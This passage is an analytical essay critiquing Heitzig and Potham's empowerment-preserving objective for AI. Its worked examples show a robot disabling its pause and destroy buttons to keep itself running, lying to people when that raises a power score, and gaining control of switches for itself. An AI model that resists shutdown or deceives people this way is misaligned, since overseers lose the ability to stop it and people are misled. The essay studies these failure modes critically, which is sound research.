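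The model of mistakes is also crude. It treats every wrong option as equally tempting, but someone who wants green paint is more likely to pick the wrong green than red. A good library catalogue also helps a reader find one book among thousands. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, so the catalogue could be modelled as a higher β, but someone would have to estimate how much higher.

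Allowing for mistakes also makes some delays count as help. Suppose a person tells a robot to do A or B, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and values success 1% less for each step it takes. If the robot obeys at once, the person has 0.67 bits of power. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the two answers differ, they have 0.89 bits. A second confirmation would cost more in delay than it saved in mistakes, according to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. (The 2025 paper recommended two confirmations, apparently because its formula left out part of the cost of waiting.)

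### The coma pill

In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma, which would end all their other options. While awake, the person can reach the equivalent of *x* = 100 goals, so the sum inside the logarithm is 100. In a coma, they can reach only one, staying alive. Having the pill adds a value *v*, between 0 and 1, for the possible goal of being in a coma.

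When the robot offers the pill, the person's power rises from log₂ 100 to at most log₂ 101, a gain of about 0.01 bits. A test that measures only this immediate change would classify the robot as helping if it offered the pill and as coercing if it then took the pill away.

The robot in the example looks further ahead. Its reward at each step is −1 divided by the sum inside the logarithm, and each later step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before. While the person is awake, having the pill improves the reward by 1/*x* − 1/(*x* + *v*), or about *v*/*x*² per step. A coma makes every later step worse by almost 1, and with the discount those later steps add up to 0.99/0.01, or 99. If *p* is the chance at each step that the person takes the pill, the robot offers it only if

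$$99\,p < \frac{v}{x^2}, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad p < \frac{v}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The robot will withhold the pill unless the person is extremely unlikely to take it, and withholding it counts as empowering over the long run. This seems right for a pill that someone might swallow by mistake. The rule that removing an option can never raise the capacity doesn't apply here, because the robot uses a running total, as Yang and colleagues did.

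Part of this strictness comes from the reward, which Heitzig and Potham designed to give extra protection to people with little power. If we use the same discount but add up bits instead, the limit is about 22*v* in a million, which is still very low.

The weakness is that *p* doesn't distinguish a slip from a decision. The woman whose brothers locked her in to stop her joining a religious order had thought her choice through. If each life open to her counts as one goal, joining would have left her with one instead of 16. The calculation therefore favours locking her in for the same reason that it favours withholding the pill, and does so more strongly the more determined she is to join.

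The same reasoning can lead the robot to protect itself. In another example, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. If it is destroyed, the person loses its help for good. With its help, the person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals, and at each step there is a 1% chance that they would press each button. The robot then never leaves the destroy button working, however little its help adds. If the chance of being destroyed is 0.1% instead, it leaves both buttons working only if the person could reach at least 92 goals without it. In most cases it leaves only the pause button working.

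*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves out the pill calculation. It still includes, as a hypothesis without formal analysis, the claim that the robot would provide the means of self-harm only if it thought the person would most probably not use them.

### A key and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in one small gridworld, where a simulated person wants to reach a square behind a locked door. Only the robot can fetch the key and open the door. It doesn't know which square the person wants to reach, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. The robot first learned a model of how the person would act for each goal, then learned how to act itself, with ζ = 2. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

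This shows that a robot can learn to raise ICCEA power in a simple case, and that it can learn to move aside without anyone programming it to. But the paper doesn't compare this robot with one that raises ordinary empowerment, which would presumably also have unlocked the door, since that lets the person reach more squares. Du and colleagues' robot moved blocks out of the way for the same reason. The experiment therefore doesn't test what is new about the measure. The person in it wasn't deceived and didn't face a long menu or a dangerous option.

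The experiment also had only one person, so it doesn't show what would have happened to a bystander. Their formula for several people should help protect bystanders, since it stops the robot from taking away someone's last choice between two options, however much one other person would gain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* has no experiments and leaves testing to a companion paper.

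### What the model has to get right

ICCEA power requires a prediction of how the person would pursue each goal, including goals they have never had. Small differences in that prediction can change the results greatly. For example, Heitzig and Potham suggest that if people typically make mistakes between 0.1% and 5% of the time, β is probably between about 3 and 7. Across that range, with ζ = 2, the best menu has between 19 and about 1,100 options, and swapping Clara's signs leaves her with between −7.8 and −19.2 bits.

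Errors may also be systematic if the system that acts on the measure influences the model. Take someone with 19 options and a β of 3. If the robot's estimate of β drifts up to 5, their calculated power rises from 2.40 bits to 3.92, although nothing has changed for them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. They call for independent researchers to look for such failures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees apply to a real person only as far as the robot's model of that person is accurate.

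Someone also has to write the list of goals. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can either let a person flip seven useless switches or let them reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of capacity and the goals give only 3.70, so a robot that maximised capacity would choose the switches. A robot that maximised ICCEA power would choose the goals, which give 2 bits by that measure, but only because the switches aren't on the list. If every pattern of switches were a goal too, the person could reach 64 of them in three steps, which is 6 bits, and this robot would also choose the switches.

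An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that the list of goals could distort the results, for example by dividing some goals into many more variations than others. It suggests making every possible state a goal to prevent tampering with the list. That would make cheating harder, but each pattern of switches and each shade of paint would count as much as getting out of the house. The paper also suggests weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. This would give the switches and the paint little weight, but the system would have to learn what people want.

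## Can influence that empowers a person still be manipulation?

Clara gained nothing from the lies about her doors, but other lies increase what people can achieve. Heitzig and Potham found that the robot they designed might sometimes tell such lies. In one of their examples, the robot gives two people false expectations of each other because this raises their total power.

### A lie that makes two people cooperate

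Suppose Ruth and Sam each have one goal, and each must cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of success. If only one cooperates, the cooperator has a 1/3 chance and the defector is certain to succeed. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance.

Each of them does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If Ruth expects Sam to defect, she should cooperate, because 1/3 is better than 1/6. If she expects him to cooperate, she should defect, because certain success is better than a 3/4 chance. Heitzig and Potham assume that both people are fully rational and that the robot can determine what each expects.

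| What they expect | What they do | Ruth's chance | Sam's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth expects Sam to defect, and Sam expects Ruth to cooperate | Ruth cooperates, Sam defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Each expects the other to defect | Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Each expects the other to cooperate | Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The expectations are correct only in the first row and in its mirror image, where Ruth defects and Sam cooperates. The robot needs to lie only to Sam to get from the first row to the second. Ruth already expects Sam to defect, and that expectation becomes false when Sam believes the lie and cooperates.

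Because each person has only one possible goal here, their ICCEA power depends only on their chance of reaching it. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred settings, and without a final exponent that doesn't affect the ranking, the robot's reward is

$$U = -\left(\frac{1}{V_{\text{Ruth}}^2} + \frac{1}{V_{\text{Sam}}^2}\right)$$

where *V* is each person's chance of success. This is −(9 + 1), or −10, when their expectations are correct, and −(16/9 + 16/9), or about −3.56, with the lie. The robot therefore prefers the lie. The average chance of success also rises, from 2/3 to 3/4, and Heitzig and Potham suggest that the higher total might justify the deception.

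The result looks different when we consider each person separately, because Ruth's power rises by 2.34 bits and Sam's falls by 0.83. If we use ICCEA power in the empowerment test, the robot counts as having helped Ruth and coerced Sam, even though it only lied to Sam.

When the test uses channel capacity, it doesn't detect Sam's loss. If we count only whether each person succeeds, Sam's capacity is 0.14 bits with or without the lie, because Ruth cooperates in both cases and his two actions have the same effects. Ruth's capacity rises from 0.03 bits to 0.14, because Sam now cooperates. By this measure, the lie helps Ruth and doesn't harm Sam, although his chance of success has dropped by a quarter.

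Lying could give the robot a higher reward even if it lowered the two people's average chance. Suppose mutual cooperation gave each person a chance of only 1/2. The same lie would still get both to cooperate, and their average chance would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. But the robot's reward would be −8, compared with −10 without the lie, because the formula gives so much weight to the person with less power.

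If Ruth and Sam didn't know who would come out ahead, both would have a reason to sign a binding agreement to cooperate. The agreement would give each of them a 3/4 chance without a lie. If Sam already knows he will win, he has no reason to sign, so the robot can get the same result from him only by deceiving or forcing him. The lie may also work only once. If each sees the other cooperate and expects the same next time, both will defect, and each will have a 1/6 chance.

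### Lies that widen someone's options

A lie can also empower the person who believes it. Suppose Irene can reach four places in a day by bus, and could reach 16 if she learned to drive. She has the money for lessons but is sure she would be hopeless. An assistant falsely tells her that an aptitude test shows she has a gift for driving, so she takes lessons and gets her licence. Her empowerment over one day rises from 2 bits to 4.

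Whether the test counts the lie as help depends on when we measure. If we measure on the day of the lie, with a horizon long enough to include the lessons, Irene's capacity doesn't change, because she could have taken the lessons anyway. The gain appears if we measure after she gets her licence, or use a running total like Yang and colleagues'. If she loses 1 bit a week during 12 weeks of lessons because she has less free time, and then gains 2 bits a week from the licence, the total breaks even 18 weeks after the lessons start. ICCEA power can show the gain immediately. Before the lie, Irene would have failed to reach 12 of the 16 places however much she wanted to go there, because she would never have tried to learn.

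Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to teach people useful skills. An honest robot could tell Irene that most people who take lessons eventually pass. If that persuaded her, her empowerment would rise by the same amount. But if the lie is more likely to get her to take lessons, a robot that maximises her power has a reason to lie.

A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper on assistants warned that an overly aggressive assistant might change how people behave, and so manipulate them. An assistant can raise a person's effective empowerment fairly directly through such manipulation. Suppose a man can walk home by two streets but always takes the same one. An assistant starts tossing a coin each evening to pick one of the streets, then falsely tells him that street is closed. If we start measuring before the toss and look at which street he is on halfway home, his effective empowerment rises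 from 0 bits to 1. It rises because his actions now vary and determine where he is, even though the assistant's coin determines his actions.

### A penalty on false expectations

To discourage lies like the one to Sam, Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty from the robot's reward. The penalty would grow with the gap between what people expect others to do and what the robot predicts those others will do. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they add that this would give the robot a reason to share its model of human behaviour with people.

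They don't specify how large the penalty should be, and they propose to measure the gap by "Shannon divergence", which could mean more than one thing. Ruth and Sam are each certain about what the other will do, and both are wrong. One common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite for such a mistake, so the robot would never tell this lie. Another, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, reaches its maximum of 1 bit for each mistake, so the two would count as 2 bits. Since the lie raises the robot's reward by 6.44, the penalty would have to be more than 3.22 per bit to prevent it.

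Either version covers only what people expect of *other people*, so it would miss the lie about Irene's talent, the swapped signs on Clara's doors, and anything false the robot told people about itself.

It can also miss lies about other people. Suppose a man is entitled to a travel grant but doesn't apply because he thinks the office will turn him down. The robot falsely tells him that it has seen his name on a list of people whose applications will succeed. He applies and gets the money, which gives him new options. The lie has reduced the penalty, because he now correctly expects the office to approve his application. Some lies even become true because people believe them. If the robot tells each of two friends that the other has already left for the café, both set off, and each is right to expect the other there.

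The robot also has to measure the gap against its own predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the penalty gives it a reason to talk people out of correct expectations.

Carroll and colleagues describe a broader approach, in which a system plans with a deliberately inaccurate model of the world where its outputs have no effect on certain parts of a person's state, which could include their beliefs. A robot that planned this way would predict no benefit from lying to Irene about her talent. But it would also predict no benefit from correcting her mistakes or telling her what its buttons do, because these actions help only by changing what she believes.

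### The master who never interferes

An influencer can also control people without deceiving them or taking anything away. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit describes the Roman idea that to be unfree is to have a master, and gives the example of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the slave lacks freedom in this sense no matter how much latitude the master allows.

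Pettit (2024) makes the same point in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. Suppose every door in front of you is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. You can go where you like only because the doorkeeper lets you. Pettit calls this "standby" control and thinks it makes your choice unfree even if the doorkeeper never uses it.

Empowerment doesn't measure control that someone has but doesn't use. If a slave can go through any of eight doors and the master never shuts one, the slave has 3 bits of empowerment, as much as a free person with the same eight doors, because the formula depends only on what the master actually does. Even if the master shut all the doors on one day in 100, chosen at random, the slave's empowerment would drop only to 2.97 bits.

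We could instead calculate the slave's empowerment assuming the master does the worst thing he could, which gives 0 bits. But a strong neighbour could lock almost anyone in a room, so a free person's empowerment would also be close to zero by this measure. Pettit's account avoids this problem by including legal protection, since the law forbids the neighbour to lock you in but nothing stops the master from doing the same to the slave.

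Heitzig and Potham's robot can limit itself in a similar way, by making binding commitments that rule out some of its actions. Their 2025 version assumes that people plan for the worst the robot hasn't ruled out, but it calculates people's chance of success from what the robot will actually do. So a robot that could do anything and chooses to be kind scores as well as one that has bound itself to be kind, if people would act the same way with both.

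Pettit's view has critics, including Niko Kolodny, who has challenged the role that Pettit and others give it in deciding what the law and the state should do. But if the view is right, someone can dominate a person while empowering them.

In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot gives a person more power while gaining even more for itself. It opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls one aspect of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay the next box. If the person can read four of the labels in a box of ten switches, they gain 4 bits and the robot gains control of the other six switches. In their follow-up, Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this sort of power-seeking is a problem if people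 gain power too. On Pettit's account, it would be a problem if the robot could use its switches to take away the person's options.

### Disabling the pause button

One way to limit a robot's control is to be able to stop it. Whether Heitzig and Potham's robot would allow this depends partly on how useful it believes it is. Suppose a person can reach the equivalent of *y* goals with the robot's help and *x* goals while it is on pause, and that being able to pause it counts as one more goal. Let *p* be the chance at each step that the person would want it on pause. With a discount of 0.99 and simple settings for the other parameters, the formulas in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* imply that the robot prefers a working pause button to none only if

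$$p < \frac{x+1}{0.99\,y\,(y-x)}$$

For *y* = 100, this gives the following limits:

| Goals the person can reach without the robot | Highest chance of pausing at which it leaves the button working |
|---|---|
| 90 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.12% |

So the more the person relies on the robot, the less it will tolerate pauses. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 calculation made this look like a rare problem. With *y* = 100 and a 1% chance of pressing each button, the robot would disable the pause button only if the person could reach no more than about one goal without the robot. Under the later formulas, it would do so if the person could reach fewer than about 49.

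Once the robot has disabled both the pause button and the destroy button, *x* drops out of its calculation, because the robot no longer expects the person to have to manage without it. If the person forgets how to do things for themselves, and *x* falls from 50 to 10, the robot's reward doesn't change. The robot also has less reason to restore the button.

This robot resembles the kindly master. It may never take away an option, and the person may have far more options than they would have alone. But the person can't stop the robot, and they keep the extra options only as long as it keeps providing them.

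To reduce this dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might break down at any step, with a probability δ greater than 1 − γ, where γ is its discount factor. This condition makes more sense once we work out how much weight the robot would then give to the time before a permanent breakdown:

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about one half. With a higher δ, the robot gives more weight to the time after the breakdown, so it has a strong reason to make sure people can manage by themselves.

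Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the robot plan as if it might become corrupt and start minimising people's power. This should discourage it from acquiring abilities it could use against people. The approach is also closer to Pettit's view, because it accounts for the harm the robot could do even if it doesn't intend any.

To apply the same idea to the slave, we could assume a 1% chance each day that the master turns cruel and shuts all eight doors for good. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the slave's average empowerment would then be about 1.5 bits instead of 3. But this result depends on the probability we choose, while Pettit considers the slave unfree even if the master is certain to stay kind.

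### Help by dishonest means

A defender of the empowerment test can accept all these cases. "Help" describes an effect of influence and "manipulation" describes a means, so the same influence can be both. The assistant manipulated Irene into taking driving lessons, and the lessons gave her more options. Her increased empowerment doesn't show that the assistant was honest.

This fits Carroll and colleagues' analysis of manipulation, which describes it by four features: the system's incentive to influence people, its intent, how unaware people are of the influence, and harm. A change in empowerment could be evidence of harm or its absence, but it doesn't show whether the other three are present.

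Carroll and colleagues also allow that some manipulation may be beneficial. One of their examples is organ donation, where registering people by default unless they opt out, instead of asking them to opt in, greatly increases registrations because changing a default takes effort. They add that one could still call this harmful for overriding people's autonomy or bypassing their reasoning.

On Pettit's account, help and manipulation can affect different choices. Pettit holds that misleading someone about an option hinders their choice and so makes them less free, even if they welcome it. The lie made Irene less free when she decided whether to take lessons, but she now has more options when she decides where to go.

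Accepting the defence means conceding that a rise in empowerment doesn't show that the influence was acceptable. This matters a great deal to someone who trains a machine to maximise the measure, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants to describe what an influencer has done. The machine has no reason to be honest when a lie would raise the measure more. Heitzig and Potham partly accept this result, writing that it isn't clear whether strategic manipulation of people's beliefs is undesirable, since their robot would do it only to increase people's total power.

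The defence that the measure describes only effects also undermines the test for coercion. Coercion, like manipulation, is a way of getting someone to do something, and a fall in empowerment doesn't show how the influencer did that any more than a rise does. A defender can still call a rise help, but can't call a fall coercion, only a loss of options.
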